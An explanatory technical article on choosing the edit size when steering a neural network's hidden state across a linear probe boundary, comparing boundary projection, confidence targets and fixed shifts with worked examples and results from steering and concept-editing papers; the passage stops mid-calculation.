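# How far to move a hidden state across a linear concept boundary

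## Hidden states, linear probes and what a concept edit has to achieve

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. The last layer produces an output, such as a grade for an X-ray or a probability for every word that could continue a sentence. The list of numbers at one layer for one input is a hidden state, written h. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and in a large language model it has thousands of dimensions.

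Nobody assigns meanings to those entries, but simple classifiers can often detect from h whether a comment is toxic, or whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. When such a classifier is linear, researchers call it a linear probe. The success of linear probes suggests a way to edit concepts. If a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, moving h along that direction should change the concept, and perhaps the network's output too. This requires choosing a direction and a distance. Many papers study the direction. As Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the distance has received far less study, even though a move that is too short changes nothing and one that is too long ruins the model's output.

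### What a probe measures

The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of an image network, without letting the classifiers influence the network. They compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many locations. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last layer they probed.

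For a concept that is either present or absent, a probe consists of a vector of weights w, one for each entry of h, and a single number b, the bias. The probe score is the weighted sum of the entries plus the bias:

s = w·h + b

A positive score counts as "present" and a negative one as "absent". The sigmoid function then squeezes the score into a probability, the probe confidence:

p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

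Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for examples with the concept and low for the rest. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and takes h at the last token of the sentence (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). The linear baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of classifiers that run on a language model's hidden states, instead averages the score over all the tokens of a text.

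A score of zero gives a confidence of exactly one half. The states with that score make up the probe boundary, which is a line when h has two entries, a plane when it has three, and in general a flat surface, or hyperplane, that cuts the whole space into two half-spaces. The vector w stands at right angles to it. Duke University's *Linear Predictors, Part 1* (2022), a set of lecture notes, has the short proof: if two points both lie on the boundary, both satisfy w·h + b = 0, and subtracting one equation from the other shows that w has a zero product with the line between them. So w points straight across the boundary. A step of length one in that direction raises the score by ‖w‖, the length of w, and it follows that a state with score s lies at a signed distance of

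s / ‖w‖

from the boundary, negative on the "absent" side and positive on the "present" side.

A two-dimensional example illustrates this. The probe has w = (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and b = −2. Two hidden states, A at (0, 0) and B at (0.32, −1.24), are both on the side where the concept is absent.

| State | Probe score s | Distance from the boundary | Probe confidence p |
|---|---|---|---|
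| A = (0, 0) | −2 | 0.4 | 0.119 |
| B = (0.32, −1.24) | −6 | 1.2 | 0.0025 |

B is three times as far from the boundary as A, but its confidence is nearly fifty times lower. Confidence is a poor measure of distance because the sigmoid flattens at both ends.

A second reason not to confuse distance with confidence is that distance depends only on where the boundary is, while confidence also depends on the length of w. Doubling the weights and the bias, to w = (6, 8) and b = −4, leaves the boundary and the distances of A and B unchanged, but the score of A becomes −4 and its confidence drops to 0.018. The length of w depends partly on how the probe was trained. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* uses a penalty on large weights, a common way to reduce overfitting, which tends to make w shorter and the probe less confident.

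### From overwriting a concept to editing a state

Concept bottleneck models avoid most of this geometry. The network first predicts a list of concepts that people have named in advance, then computes its output from that list alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this design. In its main example, a network grades knee arthritis from X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that one value, and the network recomputes the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the annotated values, fixing two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale from 0 to 3. This procedure is still a standard test, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that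 accuracy rises with each additional group of concepts the user corrects.

In the X-ray task, the annotation determines how large the correction should be. This isn't so in the other task that Koh and colleagues studied, identifying bird species. There, the part of the network that names the species took in concept scores, which can be any number, instead of values of 0 or 1. Although each concept has its own slot, knowing that a bird has black wings doesn't determine whether the score for "black wings" should be 2 or 20. They used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data for a concept that is present and the 5th for one that is absent, and described the choice as ad hoc. They also trained a version that took in probabilities, so that a person could enter the value directly. Corrections worked better in this version, but its error without any corrections was higher, at 0.224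 compared with 0.199.

An ordinary network has no slot reserved for each concept. Its layers learn whatever helps with the final task, and a concept is typically spread over many entries of h. Koh and colleagues regarded this as a serious limit on probing, because a probe may predict a concept well without making it clear how to change that concept alone in the hidden state. Researchers have since tried to make such edits. For instance, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, look for a state close to the original for which a probe predicts the requested concept values. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes a wider shift from using probe directions for measurement to using them for intervention.

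Infinitely many edits satisfy the request "make the concept present", because the concept is present everywhere in a half-space. Starting from A, for example, adding (0, 1), (4, −2) or (0.48, 0.64) brings the score to 2, but the lengths of these edits are 1, about 4.5 and 0.8.

### One number left to choose

Choosing the shortest edit removes part of this freedom. Any edit splits into a piece along w and a piece parallel to the boundary. The parallel piece doesn't change the score and only makes the edit longer, so the shortest edit that reaches a given score runs along w. In the example, that edit is (0.48, 0.64). Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, apply the same reasoning to a related problem, adjusting the balance between utilitarian and deontological reasoning in a language model. They extract one direction for each style of moral reasoning. Among the edits that bring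 the difference between the two scores to a particular value, they take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

Once the direction is fixed as w, every possible edit has the form

h' = h + t · w/‖w‖

where h' is the edited state and t is a single number. Because w/‖w‖ has length one, the edit size is simply t (or its absolute value, for a move in the opposite direction). The new score is s + t‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), each unit of t adds 5 to the score, whichever state it starts from. Any rule for deciding how far to move a hidden state along this direction is therefore a rule for choosing t, and the rules differ only in what they let t depend on.

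Published methods often write the same edit with a multiplier instead of a length. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) add α times the probe's weight vector to h, so t = α‖w‖. With α = 0.1, h moves 0.5 for the probe above and 1.0 for the same probe with its weights doubled. They note that α needs tuning for every method and model and is useless for comparing them. Instead, they compare the normalised distance between the original and edited states.

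Using w as the fixed direction assumes that Euclidean length is the right measure of how much an edit disturbs the state, and that the boundary is flat. *WAQS* (2026) replaces the flat boundary with a quadratic probe, whose direction of steepest increase varies from state to state, so no single w works for all of them. Many steering methods also use a different direction, most often the difference between the average hidden state with the concept and the average without it. That vector may not be parallel to w, but the problem of how far to move along it is the same.

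### Two aims that pull against each other

People usually move h across the boundary to change the model's downstream prediction. The probe is added from outside the network, and the later layers do not use its score. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, give a simple case. A language model has to fill the gap in "The key ... on the table" and prefers "is", since the subject is singular. If the model uses the subject's number to pick the verb, then editing the hidden state from singular to plural should produce "are". A probe that classifies the edited state as plural does not guarantee this, because its boundary may not match how the model encodes and uses number. The measure of success is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose downstream prediction changes as intended.

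The edit should also leave the other information in the hidden state unchanged. The state that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural also encodes the topic, the tense and anything else the model needs to finish the sentence, and an edit can disturb any of these as side effects. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) build both aims into the problem statement of *LiSeCo*, a method for steering the toxicity, sentiment or language of generated text. The state must end up in an allowed region while staying as close as possible to the original, to preserve the quality of the text. Others measure the two aims separately, as completeness and selectivity, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) observes that an edit of size zero is perfectly selective.

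The aims conflict because both depend on t. Up to a point, a longer move makes the downstream prediction more likely to flip. But it also disturbs other concepts more, because their directions are rarely exactly perpendicular to w. If a second concept has a probe with weights u, a move of length t along w changes that probe's score by t(u·w)/‖w‖. With u = (1, 0) in the running example, every unit of t shifts the second score by 0.6.

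*Steerable by Design* (2026) tests the difference-of-averages vector on text generated by a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. Raising the strength setting from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the score for the presence of the concept from 0.50 to 0.82, but reduced a combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the combined score was 0.04 and the concept score was still rising. The judge was finding traces of the concept in text that was no longer coherent, so anyone tuning the strength on the concept score alone would have kept increasing it.

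The usable range of t runs from the smallest value that flips the prediction to the largest that does no serious harm. Yuan and colleagues say this range is unclear for ordinary steering, and it can't be determined from the probe alone, which provides only w, b and the distance to its own boundary. The three rules below use this information in different ways to choose t, though the fixed shift does not use the distance.

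| Rule | Where the edited state ends up | What decides t |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary projection | On the probe boundary, at a confidence of one half | The state's own distance from the boundary |
| Confidence target | Past the boundary, at a confidence the user picks beforehand | The state's own distance, plus a margin that is the same for every state |
| Fixed shift | Wherever the step happens to take it, possibly still short of the boundary | One length for all states, regardless of where they start |

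## Moving the state only as far as the probe's boundary

Boundary projection moves a hidden state by exactly its distance from the probe boundary, so there is nothing to tune once the probe is trained.

The best argument for moving the state the shortest distance to the boundary is that it limits side effects on other concepts. A probe describes one concept, but the later layers may use hundreds of others, and nobody has a list of them. Suppose a probe with unit-length weights u reads one of these other concepts. An edit δ changes that probe's score by u·δ, whose magnitude is at most the edit size ‖δ‖. The shortest edit that reaches the boundary therefore has the lowest upper bound on side effects for every such concept, including those nobody has thought to measure.

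In *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) add an argument about meaning. They want a model that has read a story in English, for example, to continue it in Spanish while staying consistent with the plot. Earlier work suggests that a sentence's hidden state is closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence in the other language. From this they infer that the nearest point in the Spanish region preserves the meaning. This argument is looser, because a translation can be closer than unrelated sentences without being near the closest point of the region.

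### Deriving the shortest edit

The problem is to minimise ‖δ‖² subject to w·(h + δ) + b = 0. Since w·h + b is the score s, the condition reduces to w·δ = −s. The shortest edit to a given score runs along w, since any other component would only add length, so δ = kw for some number k. Putting this into w·δ = −s gives k‖w‖² = −s, and therefore

δ = −(s/‖w‖²) w

The length of this edit is |s|/‖w‖, the state's distance from the boundary.

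The table applies the formula to A and B from the running example, where w = (3, 4) and b = −2. It also includes a third state, C, which starts on the "present" side with a confidence of 0.993.

| State | Probe score s | Edit δ | Edit size | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 0) | −2 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| B = (0.32, −1.24) | −6 | (0.72, 0.96) | 1.2 | (1.04, −0.28) |
| C = (1, 1) | 5 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 | (0.4, 0.2) |

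The edit preserves every component of h perpendicular to w. If v is perpendicular to w, then v·δ = −(s/‖w‖²)(v·w) = 0, so v·(h + δ) equals v·h. In two dimensions, the only such direction is (0.8, −0.6), and B's component along it is 1 both before and after the edit. A state with 4,096 entries has 4,095 independent directions of this kind.

The second probe, u = (1, 0), is not perpendicular to w, so the shortest edit raises its score by 0.24 for A and 0.72 for B. From A, the longer edit (0, 0.5) would also reach the boundary, without changing that score. So the shortest edit doesn't minimize the change in every concept's score. It is the cautious choice when nobody knows which concept to protect, provided that Euclidean length is the right measure of disturbance.

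The edit also doesn't depend on the scale of the probe. Multiplying w and b by a positive number c also multiplies s by c and ‖w‖² by c², so the factors cancel in the edit. Doubling the weights and bias makes the probe more confident about A, but the edit is (4/100)(6, 8) = (0.24, 0.32), the same as with the original probe. Miscalibration, meaning a mismatch between the probe's probabilities and the true frequencies, therefore doesn't affect the edit if it comes only from this common factor. An error in b alone does change the edit, because it moves the boundary. With b = −3 and the original weights, A has to move 0.6 instead of 0.4.

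### The same projection in DeepFool

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to fool a classifier, has used the same formula. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. For a linear classifier, the projection above gives that change, with the image in place of the hidden state. A deep network has a curved boundary, so the algorithm approximates the classifier with a linear one at the current point, projects onto the linear classifier's boundary, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the average edit was 0.19 per cent of the length of the image vector, compared with 4.7 per cent for the fast gradient sign method, a cruder single-step technique.

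The algorithm could end on the boundary, where the label hasn't changed, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the final edit by 1.02. In the running example, this overshoot would bring A to a score of 0.04 and B to 0.12, or confidences of 0.51 and 0.53. B goes further past the boundary because the overshoot is 2% of the distance to it, and B starts further away. Doubling the weights and bias still doesn't move either end point.

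*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) points out that when the boundary is curved, DeepFool's edit may not meet it at right angles, as the shortest edit would, and adds a further projection to correct the direction. A linear probe's boundary is flat, so one step gives the shortest edit exactly. A more important difference is that DeepFool's boundary belongs to the classifier being attacked, so crossing it by any amount changes the output by definition, while crossing a probe's boundary may leave the model's output unchanged.

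### Leaving states alone when they are already on the right side

C already has the concept, and the formula drags it from a confidence of 0.993 down to 0.5. If the aim is to make the concept present, C needs no edit. The one-sided version of the rule moves only the states on the wrong side:

δ = −(min(s, 0)/‖w‖²) w

For A and B this gives the same edits as before, and for C it gives zero. To remove a concept instead of adding it, one replaces min with max.

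*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tests a rule of this form, called activation capping, on two chat models. The axis is a direction in the hidden states that runs between the model's default assistant persona and the other characters it can play. If a state's component along the axis is below a threshold, capping raises it to the threshold. Otherwise, the state is left unchanged. On prompts that used an assigned persona to draw out harmful answers, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A useful effect required edits at several layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

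However, the threshold in that experiment is the 25th percentile of the components measured over a large collection of role-play and ordinary responses, not a probe boundary. This percentile is close to the average for the default assistant. The result is good evidence for leaving acceptable states alone but weaker evidence for stopping at a boundary, because the edited states ended up at a typical value for the wanted persona.

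### LiSeCo: the one-sided rule as a control problem

LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), the steering method introduced earlier, applies the one-sided rule as a language model generates text. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) derives it from optimal control, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a changing system while minimizing a chosen quantity. The layers serve as time steps, and at each one the controller may add a vector to the hidden state. It must keep the state out of a forbidden region at every layer while minimizing the total squared length of the added vectors. A probe at each layer defines that region as the states whose probability of toxicity, for instance, exceeds a limit p_max.

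Solving this exactly would require working out how each edit changes all the later layers, which has no closed-form solution and would slow down generation. Cheng and colleagues therefore drop the connection between layers and solve the problem separately at each one. If the probe confidence is already within the limit, the edit is zero. Otherwise it is

δ = ((log(p_max/(1 − p_max)) − s)/‖w‖²) w

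When p_max is 0.5, the logarithm is zero and the formula reduces to projection onto the boundary. Lower values of p_max move the state further into the allowed side, so the method becomes a confidence target. The paper also solves the reverse problem, which is to minimize the probability of toxicity under a cap on the edit size. The solution is a fixed shift along w whose length always equals the cap. The confidence target and the fixed shift therefore both aim for low toxicity and a small edit, but differ in which aim is the goal and which is the constraint.

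LiSeCo guarantees that, after the edit, the probe at that layer gives the unwanted attribute a probability of at most p_max. According to a later version of the paper, controlling the hidden state would also control the text if, for every possible hidden state, the probe's output matched the score the text would receive after the remaining layers had run. A linear probe is very unlikely to match dozens of nonlinear layers everywhere, so experiments are needed to determine whether the text improves.

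Cheng and colleagues tested the method on toxicity with Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They trained probes on 30,000 labelled comments, and the probes classified 86 to 90 per cent of the validation comments correctly. The models then continued prompts taken from web text, and a separate classifier judged whether the continuations were toxic. Lowering p_max reduced the share of toxic continuations, and with p_max at 0.01 Llama did about as well as its instruction-tuned version. But the share stayed below p_max only on Mistral. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the classifier's was 0.38 on Mistral, 0.20 on Llama and 0.06 on Pythia. The samples were small, with 25 to 37 continuations per model that would have been toxic without the edit.

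The researchers rated the naturalness of each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it. Ratings stayed high overall but fell as p_max decreased, most visibly on Mistral. In one sample, Mistral continued a sentence about weekly news stories in fluent English with p_max at 0.5 or 0.3, but at 0.1 its output soon became a string of quotation marks. This is only one prompt, but a short edit is meant to avoid this kind of damage. The method also increased the time per token by 8 to 17 per cent.

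Even small edits can add up when a method applies them at many layers. The later version of the paper tests LiSeCo by steering English prompts into Spanish. Editing every layer of Mistral gave a probability of 0.975 that the text was Spanish, with a perplexity of 41.8. (Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. It is usually low for fluent text, but also for mindless repetition.) Editing only from layer 8 onwards raised the probability to 0.988 and lowered the perplexity to 11.8. In Gemma, a smaller model, editing all the layers worked slightly better. The Mistral result shows a limitation of the simplification, since making the shortest edit at each layer doesn't necessarily disturb the network as a whole the least.

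*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) returns to the connection between layers. It approximates each layer as linear near the current state so that edits across layers can be planned with classical control methods. However, its target at each layer is a chosen strength of the feature rather than a boundary. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, lists two other limitations of LiSeCo: its probes must be trained beforehand, and it works only for attributes whose regions someone has already defined.

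### Undecided is not the same as reversed

If the request was to turn a singular subject into a plural one, an edit that stops at a confidence of one half has produced a subject that is neither, at least as far as the probe can tell. This is the main objection to boundary projection, and the algebra bears it out. The edited state can also be written as

h' = Ph − (b/‖w‖²) w, with P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²

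Here I is the identity matrix, and P is the matrix that removes a vector's component along w. The second term is the same for every input, (0.24, 0.32) in the running example. So boundary projection removes h's component along w and then adds a constant vector. After the two-sided version, the probe can no longer distinguish C, which had the concept, from A and B, which did not.

Sometimes the purpose is to erase a concept. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) use the same matrix P to remove information such as gender from word vectors. They prefer this projection because it moves each vector to the closest point that contains no information usable by the classifier, which is also a reason to use it here.

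Their experiments also suggest that a single projection doesn't erase the whole concept. Other directions carry part of the same information, so Ravfogel and colleagues train a new classifier on the projected vectors, project again, and repeat. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words had dropped from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 per cent. A boundary projection stops after one round, so if the later layers also use other directions that carry the subject's number, the model will still give "is" a higher probability than "are". The experiments described below compare how often erasing and reversing a concept change the prediction.

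Defenders of the short edit can reply that a small margin is enough to break the tie. One way to add it is DeepFool's 2 per cent, and another is to move every state a fixed extra distance past the boundary. With an extra 0.05, A moves 0.45 and B moves 1.25, and both reach a score of 0.25 and a confidence of 0.56. The extra movement is small, and because the margin is a distance, it doesn't depend on the probe's scale.

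Such a margin is enough to change the probe's classification. It is enough to change the network's prediction only if that prediction flips close to the probe's boundary, and language experiments by Michaelov and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does. They used LiSeCo to make models finish stories in a different language, and tuned the limit on the probability of the original language. In a first round with limits from 0.1 down to 0.00001, the lowest values worked best. They then extended the range to 10⁻⁸, and this new minimum worked best for most of the eight models in the main test. It corresponds to a score 18.4 beyond the boundary, compared with 0.25 in the example above. The distance moved could still be modest, since a short step changes the score a lot when the probe has a long weight vector.

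With its limit tuned, LiSeCo beat a fixed shift on five of the eight models but did worse on EuroLLM and Gemma 3. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that in such cases the probe's boundary separates the two languages accurately but plays no part in choosing the output language. If so, moving the state past that boundary by any margin would not reliably change the language of the text.

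## Moving the state past the boundary to a chosen probe confidence

A confidence target moves the state across the boundary and on to a probe confidence that the user picks beforehand, written p*. The logit, which is the inverse of the sigmoid, turns p* back into a score:

logit(p*) = log(p*/(1 − p*))

For a target of 0.95 this gives 2.944. The derivation is the same as for boundary projection, except that the score has to rise to logit(p*) instead of to zero. The shortest edit is therefore

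δ = ((logit(p*) − s)/‖w‖²) w

LiSeCo uses the same formula in the opposite direction to reduce an unwanted attribute to a limit. For a state on the "absent" side, the edit length is the distance to the boundary, −s/‖w‖, plus a margin of logit(p*)/‖w‖ that is the same for every state. The table gives the lengths for the running example, where ‖w‖ = 5.

| Target p* | Target score | Margin past the boundary | Edit size for A | Edit size for B |
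|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.439 | 0.839 | 1.639 |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 0.589 | 0.989 | 1.789 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.919 | 1.319 | 2.119 |

Each additional 9 in the target confidence lengthens the edit by about the same amount. Raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.48 to the length of every edit, and raising it to 0.999 adds another 0.46. No finite edit reaches a confidence of 1.

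State C starts at 0.993, above all of these targets. The one-sided rule does not move it, while the two-sided rule would move it back by 0.41 to reach 0.95. Cheng and Amo Alonso also allow a range with a lower and an upper limit, where a state outside the range moves to the nearer limit. With a range of 0.9 to 0.99, A and B would stop at 0.9 and C would move back by 0.08 to 0.99.

### What the extra distance is for

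The main reason to move the state past the boundary is to make it resemble the states of inputs that have the concept. The later layers learned to process states from real inputs, and a good probe gives few of those a confidence near one half. For example, the model seems more likely to produce a plural verb when the subject's state has a typical probe score for plurals than when the probe can't classify it.

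However, this resemblance holds only along w, because the edit leaves the perpendicular components unchanged wherever it stops. If states with the concept also tend to differ from the others in those components, the edited B has the score of one group and the perpendicular components of the other. The rule also gives every state it moves the same score, whereas the scores of real examples vary.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a more general limit. If the model's parameters and the added vector come from continuous probability distributions, the probability that the steered state exactly matches the state of some real prompt is zero. Because the theorem rules out only exact matches, it applies to tiny edits as much as to huge ones and gives no reason to prefer one target over another.

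Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the one-sided rule on language models in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*. They fitted a logistic regression, the standard way to train the probe used here, to hidden states from a small set of contrasting prompts, for example 100 pairs. They computed a separate edit size for each input. On the 1,000 most toxic prompts in their test, the average toxicity of Llama-2-7b-chat's responses fell from 0.181 to 0.088. ActAdd, which adds a vector with a fixed scale, reduced it only to 0.162.

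That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edit size, because ActAdd also gets its direction differently, from pairs of prompts instead of a classifier. The results also depended a good deal on how the probe was trained. Zhang and colleagues got 0.088 by training the probe only on prompts whose responses turned out toxic or non-toxic as intended. Without this filter, toxicity fell only to 0.123. On the base model, Llama-2-7b, the probe trained without the filter did better. It reduced toxicity from 0.415 to 0.349, while the one trained with the filter reduced it only to 0.396, close to ActAdd's 0.403.

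The rule extends to several concepts at once. Each target is a linear condition on the edit, so Zhang and colleagues use a numerical solver to find the smallest total strength that satisfies all the conditions.

### Trading the probe's loss against distance

Laguna and colleagues do not choose a confidence in advance. Ideally, they want the closest state for which the probe outputs exactly the concept values that the user asked for. For a concept that is simply present, that value is 1, which a sigmoid never reaches. They therefore solve a softer problem, and look for the state h' that minimises

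λ · (probe loss at h') + distance from h to h'

The probe loss is low when the probe's output at h' matches the requested values. The number λ sets how much this loss counts relative to keeping h' close to the original state. An optimiser finds h' by adjusting it gradually, and the network then computes its output from h'.

Laguna and colleagues tried λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 on synthetic data with 30 concepts and on photographs of animals with 85 labelled attributes. With higher values of λ, the network's final predictions improved more steeply as the user supplied more concepts. The researchers expected this because the supplied concept values were always correct. If the user were sometimes wrong, a high λ would also pull the state more strongly towards the wrong values.

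The effect on the states fits less well with the argument from resemblance. Laguna and colleagues plotted a batch of synthetic examples along the two directions in which the original states vary most. At λ = 0.2 the edited states mostly stayed near the originals, but at λ = 0.4 many lay outside the region that the originals occupied. Their other experiments used an untuned default of 0.8. In the synthetic data, the more effective edits produced less natural states. The evidence is limited to two values of λ and two dimensions, but it shows that a state can satisfy the probe and still lie outside the usual distribution.

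They also propose retraining the later layers on edited states so that the network can handle unusual ones. On chest X-rays, supplying the correct findings improved the network's predictions only after this retraining.

#### The confidence target hidden in λ

With one concept and a linear probe, this objective is equivalent to a confidence target. Suppose the request is "present", so that the usual loss is −log σ(s'), where s' is the edited score. As before, the best edit runs along w. If it has length t, then s' = s + t‖w‖. Making the edit slightly longer adds to the distance at a rate of 1 and reduces the weighted loss at a rate of λ‖w‖(1 − σ(s')). Moving on is worthwhile until the two rates are equal, which happens at

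p* = 1 − 1/(λ‖w‖)

A state whose confidence is already above p* does not move. If λ‖w‖ is 1 or less, no state moves at all.

Laguna and colleagues specify the Euclidean distance, which taken literally is the unsquared length in this derivation. (They also tried cosine distance, which comes up below.) Programs often minimise half the squared length instead, because it is easier to optimise. The rate at which the distance term grows is then t instead of 1, and the edited score satisfies

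s' = s + λ‖w‖²(1 − σ(s'))

Since s' appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved numerically. It also depends on the starting score s, so states with different starting scores end at different confidences. The table compares the two forms for the running example.

| λ | Final confidence of A and B, unsquared distance | Final confidence of A, half squared distance | Final confidence of B, half squared distance |
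|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No move (p* = 0) | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 1.6 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3.2 | 0.9375 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

With the unsquared distance, λ = 0.4 happens to give the boundary projection, but with the squared distance it moves A well past the boundary and leaves B short of it, because squaring penalises long moves disproportionately. The squared form also has no threshold beyond which it leaves a state unchanged. At λ = 0.8 it moves even C, by about 0.02. Anyone reusing a published λ therefore has to check whether the code squares the distance and whether it omits the factor of one half, which has the same effect as halving λ.

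These numbers are for a probe with ‖w‖ = 5. They do not reproduce the experiments of Laguna and colleagues, where several concepts affect the same state at once and the probes' weight vectors have other lengths.

### Reflecting the state and going further

The stopping point can also depend on where the state started. A reflection moves the state as far past the boundary as it was short of it, so the edit is twice as long as the boundary projection. A's score goes from −2 to 2 and its confidence from 0.119 to 0.881, while B's score goes from −6 to 6. Unlike a confidence target, reflection preserves differences between states, so a state that weakly lacked the concept now weakly has it. If the two groups of real states are roughly mirror images of each other, a reflected state is about as typical of its new group as it was of its old one.

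In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) built on this idea with a method called AlterRep. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In "The skater the officers love ... happy", the missing verb lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". They wanted to know whether BERT would choose "are" more often if they changed its hidden state to represent the verb as inside the clause.

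AlterRep edits the state in four steps:

1. Train a series of linear classifiers for the concept with the repeated projections of *Null It Out*. This gives eight directions, all perpendicular to one another.
2. Split the hidden state into its components along those directions and a remainder.
3. Reverse each component whose sign indicates the wrong answer, and keep the signs of the others.
4. Multiply all eight components by a number α, and add the remainder back unchanged.

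With α = 1, the result is an exact mirror image. The default was α = 4. Along a single direction, this moves a state at distance d on the wrong side by 5d, so it ends 4d from the boundary on the right side. In the running example, measured from the probe boundary, A would move 2 units to a score of 8, and B would move 6 units to a score of 24. C, which already has the concept, would move 3 units further into its own side.

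The overshoot therefore grows with the starting distance, and B goes three times as far past the boundary as A. A state that starts only 0.01 short of the boundary ends just 0.04 past it, at a confidence of 0.55. States that start near the boundary thus remain hard to classify, while those that most clearly lacked the concept end with extreme scores. Moving every state to the same target confidence instead puts them all the same distance past the boundary.

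AlterRep's sign rule also has no bias term. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that every classifier's prediction switches to the requested side, but the proof assumes each boundary passes through the origin. The probe in the running example has b = −2, and A lies at the origin, so A's component along w is zero. Multiplying that component by any α leaves A at a score of −2. Measuring the components from the actual boundary fixes this.

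In sentences where the two nouns differed in number, moving the verb "inside" the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points. Similar edits along random directions had little effect. Other values of α gave similar results, except that α = 8, and to a lesser degree α = 6, also increased errors in control sentences where the edit should have made no difference. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such large multiples may move the state too far from the original distribution. Measurements of AlterRep's completeness and selectivity, discussed below, are relevant to this concern.

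### A threshold on attention to the image

The target can also be a score that isn't tied to a probability. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, use such a score to stop models from describing objects that are not in a picture. Their method, BRACS, doesn't train a probe. Its score is the model's attention to the image as it generates a word, averaged over the parts of the image before the softmax step that turns attention scores into weights. In 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 28 per cent of the object words with the lowest scores named something absent from the picture, compared with 9 to 12 per cent of those with higher scores.

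This score is linear in the hidden state, so its gradient g takes the place of w. If the score is below a threshold τ, BRACS adds

((τ − score)/‖g‖²) g

and otherwise it adds nothing. Jana and colleagues note that the update has a structure similar to LiSeCo's. The difference is where the score comes from. A probe may pick up information that the later layers ignore, whereas attention is part of how the model computes its output.

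BRACS cut the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned at least one absent object from 47.8 to 40.0 per cent. The share of real objects mentioned fell only slightly, from 78.9 to 77.3 per cent, so the captions weren't simply less detailed. On Qwen-VL-Chat, BRACS cut the share of captions with an absent object from 46.6 to 40.8 per cent. A rival method, SPIN, cut it to 31.0 per cent, but its captions also missed more real objects. LLaVA improved slightly on three broad benchmarks of general ability, but its score on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, fell from 58.2 to 54.8.

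Jana and colleagues varied the threshold on difficult yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, and found that it had a large effect on F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

| Threshold τ for LLaVA | F1 |
|---|---|
| No edit | 82.07 |
| −6 | 81.64 |
| −5 | 83.03 |
| −4 | 82.26 |
| −3 | 81.40 |

Changing the threshold by one unit in either direction removed most or all of the gain. Multiplying the edit by 1.5, so that the state overshot the threshold, reduced F1 to 81.70, also worse than no edit. Jana and colleagues selected the threshold on the same questions, so the 83.03 is probably somewhat inflated. The best threshold for Qwen was −6, so a threshold that suits one model does not carry over to another.

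### When the same confidence means a different distance

A confidence of 0.95 sounds as if it should mean the same thing for every probe. But the distance needed to reach it depends on the length of w, and so on regularisation, the penalty on large weights during training. Suppose a stronger penalty divides w and b in the running example by ten. The boundary projection still moves A by 0.4, but the score of A is now −0.2 and ‖w‖ is 0.5, so reaching 0.95 takes an edit of

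(2.944 + 0.2)/0.5 = 6.29

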